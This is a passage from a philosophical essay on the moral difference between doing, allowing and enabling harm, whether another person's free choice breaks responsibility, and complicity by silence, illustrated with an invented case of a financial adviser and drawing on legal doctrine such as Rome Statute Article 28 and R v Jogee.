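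Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category "enabling", which they define as doing something relevant to a harm when no complete causal process connects the act to the harm. They think that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. In simple cases, a complete causal process involves a transfer or release of energy. They count removing the rock that holds a cart at the top of a hill as doing harm, because it releases stored energy, and Gallows seems to be a case of doing harm for the same reason. Woollard objects that an online donation or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence. The objection matters for Ana's case, because her savings disappear through signatures and bank transfers.

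### How people classify these cases

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people treat enabling as a separate category. They ran three experiments, each with 240 American users of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one short story in which a runaway cart injures a man, Tom. Depending on the story, John pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart.

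Each story had two versions. In one, John knew that Tom would get hurt and could easily have avoided it. In the other, he didn't know and nobody could have expected him to know. Thirty people read each of the eight versions in each experiment.

Participants in the first experiment chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

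| What John does | Does he know? | "Allowing", from two options | "Enabling", from three options | Should compensate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushes the cart | No | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Does not stop the cart | Yes | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Does not stop the cart | No | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Yes | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | No | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
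| Removes the rock | Yes | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removes the rock | No | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

When people chose among three options, "enabling" was the most common answer for both blocking Tom's escape and removing the rock. But when John knew what would happen if he removed the rock, only one more person chose "enabling" than "doing". The results on compensation are clearer. People thought that John owed about as much if he knowingly removed the rock as if he knowingly pushed the cart. If he removed the rock unknowingly, they thought he owed no more than someone who had unknowingly failed to stop the cart.

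These differences may not all be due to foresight, because the versions in which John knew also stated that he could easily have avoided the harm. The results also fit badly with a claim that Woollard attributes to Barry and Øverland, that a person's knowledge affects judgements about removing barriers but not judgements about clear cases of doing and allowing. John's knowledge made almost no difference when he failed to stop the cart. But when he pushed it, 17% of people chose "allowing" if he knew that Tom was there, and 43% if he didn't. People may partly be deciding how much to blame John and then picking a word to match. If so, the experiments are better evidence about blame and compensation than about where the line between doing and enabling falls.

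### When the danger is a person's choice

In most of these examples the danger is a fall, a boulder or a runaway cart. Foot also considered a tyrant who threatens to torture five men unless we torture one. If refusing were as bad as torturing the five ourselves, anyone could make it our duty to do something terrible by threatening to do something worse. Foot replied that if we refuse, we only fail to aid the five, whereas if we agree, we injure someone. So for a person who stands by, a human threat is much like a natural one, because in both cases the bystander did not start the harmful sequence.

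The comparison is less straightforward for enabling, because Ana still has to decide to buy after the adviser lifts the lock, whereas once John removes the rock, the cart will hit Tom unless something else stops it. These accounts do not settle whether a single harmful sequence can include another person's decision. If it can, the adviser who hands Ana the form starts the sequence that ruins her, and therefore does harm. If Ana's decision starts a new sequence, the adviser has only given her an opportunity.

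Foot noticed that some acts of this kind fit neither "doing" nor "allowing" very well, such as bringing about a man's death by getting him to sea in a leaky boat. She also thought that having someone killed, though not strictly killing him, seems just the same morally. In these examples, the fact that another person acts before the death is no defence. But the man in the boat presumably doesn't know about the leak, and the hired killer is carrying out someone else's plan. Ana knows about the risk and makes her own decision, so the adviser has a stronger defence than either the man who supplied the boat or the man who hired the killer.

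### Letting oneself do harm

A person who stands by may also have helped create the danger. Suppose the adviser introduced Ana to the salesman in the spring and says nothing in the autumn when she is about to sign. Philosophers call a similar problem "letting oneself do harm".

In Poisoner, one of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman puts lethal poison in a teapot in the morning. A man drinks from the pot at the same time every afternoon and will die unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she will let her earlier act become a killing, though her silence will not itself be one.

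Hanna's discussion suggests that this silence falls between doing harm and merely allowing it. Suppose the poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must warn him, although someone who had poisoned nobody should save the five. Her silence is therefore harder to justify than merely allowing harm. Now suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over an unconscious man on a mountain path. It seems that she may not do so. If staying silent amounted to killing the five, she would be choosing between killing five people and killing one, and should kill the one. Her silence is therefore easier to justify than doing harm.

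Persson finds such a middle position hard to defend. He asks why what we are doing now should matter more than what we did before, and he sees a special concern about one's own violations of rights as "repulsive moral self-indulgence". One possible answer is that the concern is for the victim. Because the poisoner put him in danger, the man who drinks the tea has a claim on her that he doesn't have on a passer-by.

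Unruh argues that cases of letting oneself do harm are far more common than the strange examples suggest. For instance, when people decide whether to limit the climate change their past emissions will cause, they are deciding whether to let themselves do harm. Anyone who sets up another person's choice and then lets them make it may be in the same position.

The poisoner's first act was wrong, whereas the adviser may have introduced Ana to the salesman in good faith. But if the adviser later learns what will probably happen and says nothing, the adviser lets that introduction contribute to the loss of Ana's savings. The adviser therefore has a stronger reason to warn her than a stranger at the next desk would have, even apart from the duties of the job.

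### The four versions of Ana's case

The accounts apply to the adviser as follows, leaving aside any earlier part in setting up the choice:

| Account | Watching | Lifting the lock | Handing over the form | Investing with consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn and Bennett | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Foot, as usually read, and Rickless | Allowing | Allowing, by enabling | Depends on the role of Ana's choice | Doing |
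| McMahan | Allowing | Depends on who provided the lock and how it works | Not a barrier case | Doing |
| Woollard | Allowing | Probably allowing, because Ana asked | Depends on the role of Ana's choice | Doing |
| Hanser, Hall, Barry and Øverland | Allowing | A third category | Depends on the role of Ana's choice | Doing |

The lock case would look worse if Ana had not asked the adviser to lift the lock. On Woollard's account, removing a victim's own barrier is normally part of the harmful sequence, because we expect other people to leave the property we are using alone. If Victor asked Bob to drive his car away, that expectation would no longer apply. McMahan also accepts that one person can act on another's behalf, as when a doctor disconnects someone from life support at the request of the person providing it. An adviser who lifts Ana's lock because she asks acts for her in much the same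 way.

Foresight does little to change these classifications. Someone who pushes a cart into Tom does harm whether or not they know he is there, and an adviser who is 95% sure that Ana will sign is still only watching. Persson and Savulescu's definition of letting something happen does require that the person knows, or correctly believes, that they can prevent it. But even on this definition, a more confident forecast would not turn watching into doing.

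Foresight matters much more to what the adviser owes Ana. In the experiments by Barry and colleagues, the average compensation rating rose from 2.63 to 4.27 when John knew that the cart would hit Tom and could easily have stopped it. That is only just above the middle of the scale, but in the story John had no special duty to protect Tom, whereas Ana's adviser has duties to her. An adviser who expected a loss and invested Ana's savings anyway also couldn't treat the loss as bad luck, so he would have to rely on her consent.

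## Another person's free choice between act and harm

Foot's account left open whether a harmful sequence can run through another person's decision. When the adviser first replies that the choice was Ana's own, the adviser assumes that it cannot, and so that responsibility for whatever followed Ana's signature is hers. Philosophers use the term "intervening agency" for a voluntary act that comes between one person's conduct and a harm. Some think such an act ends the first person's responsibility for the harm, others think it only reduces that responsibility, and others think it makes no difference.

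### The voluntary intervention principle

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the reply its best-known form in *Causation in the Law*. Under their rule, which Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, calls the voluntary intervention principle, a second person's act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second person:

- acts freely, deliberately and with the relevant information,
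- is not acting in concert with the first person, and
- either intends the harm or recklessly courts it.

English courts have endorsed the principle, although du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, finds that it fits their decisions badly.

Ana signs freely and deliberately. She is informed only if she has heard the adviser's percentages, since knowing that an investment is risky is very different from knowing that it will probably fail. She doesn't intend to lose her savings, but if she has heard the odds and signs anyway, she arguably invites the loss.

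The principle that a free choice breaks the link between earlier conduct and a later harm fits the form case best. In the lock case, Ana and the adviser cooperate in lifting the lock, so they arguably act in concert. In the watching case, the adviser has started nothing, so there is no earlier act to excuse. In the consent case, Ana agrees first, and then the adviser, freely and knowing the odds, makes the investment. On this principle, the adviser's choice would therefore break the link. Ana's agreement may still matter as consent, but not as an intervention.

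The principle does not depend on what the first person foresaw, so it would relieve someone of responsibility whether they were 95% sure of what Ana would do or had no idea. If it is a sound moral principle as well as a rule of criminal law, then premise 3 fails whenever the foreseen harm comes through an informed adult's free choice. The principle would presumably also relieve the adviser who watches, because it would be odd to blame someone more for seeing Ana sign than for handing her the form.

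### Whether a free choice can have a cause

Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, set out the standard defence of this idea in 1985. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, quotes it at length, and notes that Kadish offered it as the reasoning behind the common law without saying whether it was sound. Natural events follow one another with a kind of necessity, Kadish wrote, whereas people choose their actions. When one person helps another to commit a crime, "no one and nothing" causes the criminal's action. Capps breaks the argument into steps. Adapted to Ana, they run as follows:

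1. Ana is morally responsible for signing.
2. People are morally responsible only for actions that they freely choose.
3. Earlier events do not predetermine a freely chosen action.
4. An action that earlier events do not predetermine has no cause.
5. So the adviser did not cause Ana to sign by handing her the form.
6. The form could lead to the loss only through her signature, so the adviser did not cause the loss either.

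The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects step 3. He thinks that people are free to do something, roughly, if they would choose it if they wanted it badly enough, and would do it if they chose it. Both conditions could hold for someone whose wants were settled long ago. Capps doubts that this is what freedom amounts to. Suppose Alice is in a locked room, and the door will open if an implant in her brain detects that she has chosen to leave. She meets both conditions, but she is locked in until she makes that choice. Capps accepts that another theory might reconcile freedom with predetermined choices, so the example shows only that Moore's reply is inconclusive.

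Capps prefers a reply that takes no side on free will. "Cause" can mean a complete cause or a partial one, and step 4 is plausible only for complete causes. Even the freest action has partial causes, such as the agent's parents having had a child. But a person can be responsible for a harm without being its complete cause. A man who kills someone by pressing the pedal of an elaborate machine is a murderer, even though he is only a partial cause of the death because the rest of the machine has to work too. This reply seems right, because Ana would have left her money where it was if nobody had asked her, so the form was at least part of the reason she signed.

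### Whether the principle has another basis

A supporter of the principle can give up the claim about causes. According to du Bois-Pedain, Glanville Williams admitted that human behaviour can be studied as the effect of causal influences, and insisted only that the autonomy doctrine should govern how we assign responsibility. But then supporters need another reason to assign responsibility this way. Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, writes that the idea that intervening agency reduces responsibility "remains an intuition in search of a foundation".

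In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) tested the intuition on two coaches of a pistol team. One recklessly holds target practice beside a footpath, and a student's stray bullet kills a walker. The other chooses a reasonably safe place, but knows that a student has threatened to kill a man who often goes there, and the student shoots him. If the chance of death was the same in both cases, someone who looks only at consequences has no reason to blame the second coach less, and someone who thinks murder is morally worse than a fatal accident has a reason to blame her more. So the student's free choice doesn't count in her favour on either view.

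Kadish also considered whether human behaviour is too unpredictable for anyone to be held responsible for risking what another person might do. He answered that "people aren't all that unpredictable", and that a charge of recklessness would require a substantial risk that the person knew about. He concluded that the law's attitude really comes from an ethic of individualism, under which people who act lawfully should not have to hold back because others might commit wrongs. He thought this ethic was deeply ingrained but hard to justify, although he opposed extending the criminal law because America already overuses it.

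The ethic has some merit, because advisers who had to refuse a form to every client who might regret signing it would be treating adults like children. But this is mainly a reason not to make people act on vague worries about what others might do. It has less force when an adviser knows the client, the investment and the likely result.

### The symmetry argument

Blomberg goes further and argues that a free choice in between need not reduce the first person's blame at all. His argument compares the two cases about Stringer: Testimony, in which Stringer tells Omar the truth, and Lone Killer, in which he fires the gun himself with the same 0.8 chance of success. It runs:

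1. Stringer directly controls only a small bodily act. He moves his tongue and lips in Testimony, and his trigger finger in Lone Killer. He does so freely, knowingly and on desires of his own, so he is responsible for the act.
2. The act is wrong and shows ill will, because he intends and foresees that it will cause Mouzone's death. So he is blameworthy for it.
3. If people are blameworthy for an act because they intended and foresaw a certain result, and the act leads to that result in roughly the way they expected, then they are also blameworthy for the result and for bringing it about.
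4. In both cases, the act leads to Mouzone's death in roughly the way Stringer expected.
5. So Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases.

The argument depends on premise 3, which assumes that people can be to blame for results that are partly a matter of luck. After Stringer pulls the trigger, a bird might fly into the bullet's path, and he can do nothing about that. Blomberg does not defend this assumption. But someone who rejects it would have to say that in Lone Killer, too, Stringer is to blame only for trying to bring about the death, not for the death itself, which would remove the contrast between the two cases. For people who accept the assumption, the symmetry follows because none of the premises refers to whether the act leads to the death through a bullet or a person.

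### Four objections to the symmetry argument

Some philosophers object that nobody can cause another person's free action, which would make premise 4 false in Testimony. Blomberg answers that this view makes ordinary life hard to understand, since asking for directions normally causes someone to give them. A free person may decide whether another's act takes effect, just as a man with the antidote may decide whether a poisoning kills. But if the man withholds the antidote, the poisoner is still a cause of the death.

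Omar can also be both free and predictable. Some people who believe that free will is undetermined hold that we shape our own characters through "torn" decisions, which nobody could predict with more than 50% confidence. But those decisions can be in the past, and later choices may follow from the character they formed. The adviser's 95% forecast is therefore no evidence that Ana was unfree.

A second objection is that Stringer is responsible for the outcome that Omar kills Mouzone, but only in a second-class way, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he was in no state to avoid. Blomberg thinks the driver's responsibility seems second-class because he was reckless, not because it derives from his earlier drinking. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, his responsibility would be first-class. Stringer's responsibility also derives from an earlier act, but he intended the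 death.

The third objection is that the causal link in Testimony is fragile. Omar might have turned back if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house, whereas little could have stopped a bullet. Several philosophers think that responsibility, or at least full blame, requires a link that would have survived such changes. Blomberg replies that some people's actions are very dependable, and that Omar may be so vengeful that hardly anything would stop him. More importantly, a fragile link doesn't excuse someone who can foresee the result. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a supremely intelligent being, Diana, who creates a human zygote after working out that the person who grows from it will do a particular thing thirty years later. Many small changes could have spoiled her plan, but if the thing is a murder, Diana seems responsible for it because she knew none of those changes would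 happen.

Blomberg concludes that what matters is whether a person can intend and foresee the path from their act to the death. He cites Michael Zimmerman's *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985) in support of this and as an early criticism of the pie model of blame. The main case against the voluntary intervention principle is that Omar's blame does not change Stringer's, and that a robust causal link matters mostly because it makes the result easier to foresee.

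The last objection appeals to the autonomy doctrine as a policy. Blomberg responds with another case, Deception. The death that Omar wants to avenge was an accident, but Stringer uses forged evidence to convince him that Mouzone was the murderer. Many people would hold Stringer responsible for the killing that follows. Yet Stringer has the same aim and can predict Omar's reaction equally well whether he lies or tells the truth. Blomberg allows that the doctrine may still be good law, because courts can't easily find out what someone foresaw, and lies, threats and orders are evidence of foresight.

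Hart and Honoré could answer that the lie matters because it prevents Omar from making an informed choice. That explains why Omar has a complaint against Stringer in Deception, but not why Mouzone, who dies in both cases, should have less of a complaint when Stringer tells the truth. Ana, however, is both the person who chooses and the victim, so whether the adviser told her the truth does affect her complaint as a victim.

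### From intending a harm to foreseeing it

The symmetry argument covers only acts intended to cause harm. It therefore does not apply to the watching adviser, who does nothing, or to the adviser in the form case, who does not intend Ana to lose anything.

Suppose that Stringer doesn't want Mouzone dead. He tells Omar the truth because he thinks a bereaved man deserves to know, though he still puts the probability of the killing at 0.8. Most people would blame this Stringer less, because he no longer shows the same ill will and may even have been right to speak. Omar's freedom can't explain the difference, since Omar is as free as before. Motive also matters when no one else's choice comes between act and harm, as with the tactical bomber who foresees civilian deaths without aiming at them. An adviser who only foresees Ana's loss may therefore be less to blame than one who wants it, but this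 doesn't support the claim that her choice cleared the adviser.

It is harder to show that the adviser did anything wrong. Handing over a form is an ordinary part of the job. It is wrong only if the expected loss counts against it strongly enough, and a defender of the autonomy doctrine will say that a loss Ana freely brings on herself doesn't count at all. Du Bois-Pedain supports the opposite view, that the foreseeable results of an act are among the reasons against it. A 76% chance that Ana will lose her savings does seem like something the adviser should consider before handing over the form. Her right to run her own affairs may outweigh that risk, but this wouldn't make the risk irrelevant.

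The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a rule that takes foresight into account directly. As du Bois-Pedain reports it, the more expectable a person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm, even if it is voluntary. Behaviour can be expectable because most people would do the same, or because whoever acted earlier knew something particular about the individual. The adviser's forecast rested on that second kind of knowledge, so Feinberg's rule tends to preserve the adviser's causal connection to Ana's loss.

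But Feinberg also asked how strong a push the second person needed. If a slight one was enough, that person's own character explains most of the act, and the act is more fully theirs. Ana needed only a form, so her signature was both very expectable and very much her own, and Feinberg's two ideas support opposite conclusions. Du Bois-Pedain adds that an easily triggered reaction does not excuse someone who consciously exploits the other person's weakness. An adviser who hands over the form because Ana asked for it is not exploiting her weakness, but one who waits for the evening when she is most likely to say yes may well be.

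### How risks multiply along a chain

A simpler reason for judging the earlier person less severely is that they usually take a smaller risk. Once Ana has agreed, the chance of a loss is 80%, but when the adviser hands her the form it is 76%, because she might still refuse. A poor forecaster who saw a 30% chance that she would agree would put the risk at 24% (0.30 × 0.80). If blame depends partly on how much risk a person knowingly takes, the poor forecaster's blame should be reduced a lot and the adviser's very little.

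| Expected chance that Ana agrees | Expected chance of a loss | Discount from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 70% |
| 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 95% | 76% | 5% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 1% |

Someone who is certain what another person will choose is no less responsible on the grounds that the person might have chosen differently. The better someone can predict the choice, the weaker that defence becomes.

The discount also does not depend on free will. If Ana were certain to sign but the post lost one letter in twenty, an adviser who mailed her the form would create the same 76% risk.

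A longer chain makes a greater difference, but again mainly for people who foresee little. Suppose Ana and three colleagues at the firm must all approve the investment. If the adviser thinks each of them is 95% likely to agree, given that the others have agreed, the risk of a loss is still about 65%. At 30% each, it falls to about 0.65%. Kadish accepted that enough intervening people would make a risk too small to count as reckless, but denied that one person must do so.

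Bazargan-Forward shows that the earlier person sometimes takes the greater risk. His example, which came from a referee, is abstract, but it can be illustrated with a car owner who leaves the keys in the car overnight. There is a 95% chance that a drunk will take the car and a 5% chance that a sober teenager will. The drunk would have a 95% chance of injuring someone, and the teenager a 5% chance. Leaving the keys therefore creates a 90.25% chance of an injury caused by the drunk and a 0.25% chance of one caused by the teenager, or 90.5% in total. (The paper prints 0.0025% for the smaller figure, but 5% of 5% is 0.25%.) Suppose that the teenager takes the car and injures a pedestrian. The teenager took a 5% risk, while the owner took a 90.5% risk. Anyone who still thinks that the teenager behaved worse needs an explanation other than the size of the risk.

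### Whether the chooser wrongs the enabler

Bazargan-Forward's explanation is that the person who acts last commits two wrongs. In one of his cases, a construction employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal drives it and damages property. If the vandal escapes, the owners can demand compensation from the employee. By taking the bulldozer, the vandal turns the employee's carelessness into a contribution to the damage and makes the employee liable for it. The employee had no such power over the vandal, because leaving the keys only gave the vandal an opportunity. So the vandal wrongs the employee as well as the owners. If the employee had left the brake off and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, he would also be liable, but nobody would have wronged him.

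More generally, Bazargan-Forward thinks that a person has a claim that others not use her actions for wrongful ends she rejects, if that would make her liable. A chooser may therefore be liable to greater harm in self-defence or the defence of others. Breaking the vandal's wrist might be too much just to protect the property, but permissible if it also saves the employee from becoming liable.

Whether this holds for an enabler who was sure of the outcome is less clear. Bazargan-Forward says that foresight doesn't matter as long as the enabler did not want the harm. He compares the enabler to a woman who goes out for ice cream in a dangerous neighbourhood as an act of defiance, knowing that someone will very probably mug her, and who is still wronged by the muggers. But the comparison is weak, because the woman is doing nothing wrong and risks only her own safety, whereas the enabler wrongfully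 puts other people at risk.

Bazargan-Forward's own example of a man who throws his unwanted guns out of a car window in a crime-ridden area is closer. Someone predictably picks up a gun and commits a murder. Bazargan-Forward maintains that the murderer wrongs the man who threw the gun away, but that the man can't complain without hypocrisy. If the man had been certain of the murder, it would be hard to accept that the murderer wronged him at all. He would have known that he was making himself liable and decided that getting rid of his guns was worth it. The claim is not incoherent, since he might still have preferred the murderer to hold back, but it is hard to see what the murderer did to him that he had not already accepted.

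Even where the claim holds, it makes the chooser's conduct worse but doesn't make the enabler's any better, and Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether intervening agency ever does. The claim applies to Ana only if her choice was wrong. If she risked only her own money, she wronged nobody by signing, so the adviser can't complain that she made a harmless form ruinous.

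## Complicity by failing to prevent

Complicity is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that someone else commits. If Ana wronged nobody by signing, the adviser can't be complicit in her choice, though the adviser may have failed her in other ways. We need a case in which the chooser harms another person to test whether foreseeing a choice and being able to prevent it can make someone an accomplice.

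Suppose Ben, who works at the adviser's firm, is about to move Ana's savings into his own account. Carla, a temporary worker at the next desk, has seen the transfer form and is certain he will send it. One call to the bank would stop him. She doesn't call, and Ben, who has no idea anyone saw the form, takes the money. Carla did wrong, since calling would have been almost no trouble, but it is unclear whether she was an accomplice to the theft or only a bystander who failed to help.

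Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, says that an accomplice without an excuse or justification bears some responsibility for the wrong itself, and may owe the victim an apology or compensation. In Donohue's example, Agatha tells her roommate Brianna that she plans to cheat in an exam. Brianna hopes she won't, but nods along and says nothing. Agatha would have cheated anyway. Donohue thinks that Brianna is partly responsible for the cheating, though less so than Agatha, and that this doesn't reduce Agatha's responsibility. Donohue acknowledges the rival view that Brianna is responsible only for failing to talk to her friend.

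### Whether silence contributes to a wrong

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that accomplices always contribute causally to a wrong, but do so through the principal, the person who commits it. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in without food kills the child. A parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the toddler doesn't kill the child, but may be complicit in the killing. Both parents contribute to the death by omission, but the second does so through another person's act of killing. On this account, Carla can be an accomplice, because Ben would not have got the money if she had called.

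Gardner also thinks that everyone has reason to prevent wrongs, whoever commits them. This could make us all accomplices to countless crimes, but he avoids that result on practical grounds. People are usually better placed to avoid their own wrongs than to prevent other people's, so it would be inefficient to give both the same attention. How well placed someone is depends on things like their relationship to the wrongdoer, where they are and how much they know. So he thinks that merely failing to prevent a wrong is often, but not always, too little for complicity.

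Foresight weakens this limit. Carla knows what Ben will do and can stop him with little effort, so she can't say that minding her own business was a better use of her attention. She might be justified in leaving the matter to someone better placed, such as Ben's manager, but not if she is the only one who knows. Gardner's account therefore supports something close to premise 3, and a party that forecasts better could be complicit in more wrongs.

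Lepora and Goodin also require a causal or potentially causal contribution, but they are more lenient towards people who stay silent. In *On complicity and compromise*, they write that someone who wilfully overlooks a wrong may contribute nothing to it, and so not be complicit. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives connivance (tacit assent) and condoning (granting forgiveness) as examples of shady conduct that is not in itself complicity. Either becomes complicity if it contributes to a harm, for instance if criminals know that a witness won't report them and so commit another crime. Carla's silence would have helped Ben if he had noticed her look away and felt safe to go on, but it played no part in his thinking.

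The summary also gives their formula for an accomplice's blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Responsibility" here depends on how voluntarily the person acted and on what they knew. Carla doesn't share Ben's purpose, so if she also contributed nothing, she bears no blame as an accomplice, no matter how certain she was or how much Ana lost.

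This result follows only if her silence contributed nothing to the theft, which Gardner would deny. In the summary's quotation from the book, complicity involves "committing an act", and Carla committed none. But the theft depended on her silence as much as it might have depended on a password if she had given him one. If omissions can be causes, it is hard to see why this one did not contribute.

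### Whether an accomplice must share the aim

Christopher Kutz holds that what makes someone an accomplice is the intention to participate in the wrong, even without any causal contribution to it. Donohue's later paper *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* discusses this approach and groups Lepora and Goodin with Kutz, although their own summary makes causal contribution central. The approach easily explains why a getaway driver is complicit in a bank robbery, since she drives in order to help. It can also explain some silences, since a museum guard who purposely leaves the alarm off as a thief walks past is taking part in the theft.

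Carla is not complicit, because she doesn't stay silent in order to help Ben. Her certainty that he will steal makes no difference, just as a tactical bomber's certainty that civilians will die doesn't make him a terror bomber. If she disliked Ana and kept quiet so that the theft would succeed, she would be much more like the guard.

Carla's reasons do seem to matter, but this approach excuses too many people. Donohue imagines a board member, Benedict, who knows that his company is doing something seriously wrong and says nothing to the other directors, the regulators or the press. He may have no plan to help or to interfere. Most people would still call him complicit, without first finding out what he hoped his silence would achieve.

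### A duty to reason with the wrongdoer

Donohue's own account starts from the duties people have towards one another's moral reasoning. These include speaking sincerely and taking reasonable care not to create or confirm false beliefs in others. Someone who fails in such a duty regarding another person's act is complicit if that person goes on to do wrong. Benedict is complicit because his role required him to object. Donohue doesn't specify exactly what these duties require, but borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's idea of a duty to object to what is false or harmful. This duty, like the duty of charity, doesn't apply on every occasion, and it depends partly on the speaker's social position.

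An observer who is certain of the outcome will say that there was no point in speaking. Donohue gives three answers:

- People often can't be certain that an objection will fail.
- A duty can hold even when fulfilling it does no visible good, as with some promises.
- It is often wrong to predict that others will act badly, because we should treat them as people who can respond to reasons.

The last answer directly opposes using foresight as an excuse. Donohue does allow that we sometimes know others will act badly and have to limit the damage.

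The dissertation goes further, claiming that even if talking to Agatha would make her more likely to cheat, Brianna may talk to her, and should, unless the circumstances are exceptional. This may be good advice for friends who can only guess at each other's reactions, but it is bad advice for Carla if she knows that talking to Ben would only make him hurry. In that case, she should ring the bank.

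Suppose instead that Carla spends an hour explaining to Ben why stealing is wrong, fails to persuade him, and goes home without calling anyone. She seems to have done her duty to reason with him, yet Ana has nearly as strong a complaint against her as before. Donohue could reply that the duty sometimes extends to reporting, since in another of her examples someone who knows that a colleague is harassing students must report him. But Carla's report to the bank would protect Ana whether or not it affected Ben's reasoning, so a duty to make it looks more like a duty to prevent the theft.

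The getaway driver causes a similar difficulty, because she may have argued against the robbery throughout the drive to the bank. Donohue answers that actions express moral views, and that by driving she acts as though the robbery were permissible. That may be true, but a simpler explanation of her complicity is that she drove the robber there. The dissertation claims only that a failure to reason with someone is one way of becoming complicit. This is easier to accept than the later paper's claim that all complicity involves such a failure.

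### Able and bound to prevent

Benedict sits on the board, while Carla only has a desk nearby. Thomas Aquinas made a similar distinction in the thirteenth century, when he asked who besides a thief has to repay the victim. *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken*, an article in his *Summa Theologiae*, lists nine ways of sharing in a theft, including command, counsel, silence and "not preventing". But someone who fails to prevent a theft owes restitution only if they were "able and bound" to prevent it. His example is rulers whose neglect lets thieves prosper, since they are paid to uphold justice. An ordinary person who doesn't resist or denounce a thief owes nothing. Aquinas was writing about repayment, so his rule concerns liability more directly than blame.

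Another reason for a duty condition does not depend on theology. Greasley (2023), in *How Omissions Aren't Special*, points out that everyone fails to prevent an unlimited number of bad things, for instance by not giving more to charity. We can pick out one of these as a particular person's omission only because that person had a duty to act, or because others could expect it of them. Requiring foresight and the power to prevent narrows the field, but not enough, because someone who knows exactly which famine their gift would relieve has both.

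Carla presumably had some duty to act, since most people think we should prevent serious harm when it takes almost no effort. But she would have had the same duty if a computer fault had been about to wipe out Ana's savings. She failed to help Ana, and it is incidental that a thief was involved. The adviser's job, however, includes guarding Ana's money against people like Ben, so an adviser who sees the form and stays silent fails to provide the protection that was supposed to stop him. That is a good reason to say that the adviser, unlike Carla, has a part in the theft.

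| Account | Carla, unnoticed by Ben | Carla, if her silence reassures Ben | Ana's adviser, silent and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner | Complicit if well placed to stop him | Complicit | Complicit |
| Lepora and Goodin | Not complicit | Complicit if she knows the effect | Not complicit unless the silence contributes |
| Kutz | Not complicit | Not complicit unless she means to help | Not complicit unless the adviser means to help |
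| Donohue | Complicit only if she had a duty to speak up | Complicit only if she had a duty to speak up | Complicit |
| Aquinas | Not complicit | Not complicit through silence alone | Complicit if the job includes guarding the money |

As a claim about complicity, premise 3 must also require that the foreseeing party have a duty to protect the victim from this kind of wrong. But premise 3 is only a claim that the party shares responsibility for the harm, and someone can be responsible for a harm without being complicit in the wrong that caused it. If a failure to act can be a cause, Sartorio's principle applies to Carla, because the loss was a likely result of her silence. In that case, she is a bystander who did wrong and also bears some responsibility for what happened to Ana.

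### Commanders and other superiors

The law comes closest to premise 3 in its treatment of people who command others. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, as published by Public.Law, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under these conditions:

1. The forces were under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control.
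2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crimes or about to commit them.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes.
4. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The knowledge and the power to prevent resemble premises 1 and 2. The commander need not want the crimes or do anything to help. The standard of knowledge is lower than in premise 1, since a commander who foresaw nothing can be guilty. Civilian superiors, however, can be guilty only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them, according to the part of Article 28 that appears in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal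 law* describes this as a higher standard. It would cover a wilfully blind manager but not a careless one.

The idea is older than the court. A factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) traces it to trials after the Second World War and to a 1977 treaty, under which a subordinate's guilt does not absolve superiors who knew of the crime or should have known from the information they had.

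The commander differs from Carla in having authority. An army gives a commander control over armed people on the understanding that the commander will restrain them. A journalist who learned of a planned massacre and could have stopped it by publishing would meet the conditions about knowledge and power, but Article 28 would not apply. Ben's manager is in something like a commander's position, though theft is not a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine makes superiors guilty of their subordinates' crimes or only of failing in their own duty. The wording of Article 28 favours the first reading, because it makes the commander responsible "for crimes".

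### Foresight and intent in English criminal law

English law treats an accomplice as guilty of the same offence as the principal. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues for abandoning this form of liability. For about thirty years, the law also held that a person who set out to commit one crime with someone else was guilty of a second crime committed by their partner if they had foreseen that it might happen and had carried on.

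Hughes and Toulson (2016) ended that rule in *R v Jogee*, in a judgment the three other judges agreed with. Ameen Jogee and a man called Hirsi went at night to the house of a woman they knew. Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and killed her partner, while Jogee stood outside hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part by encouraging Hirsi and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

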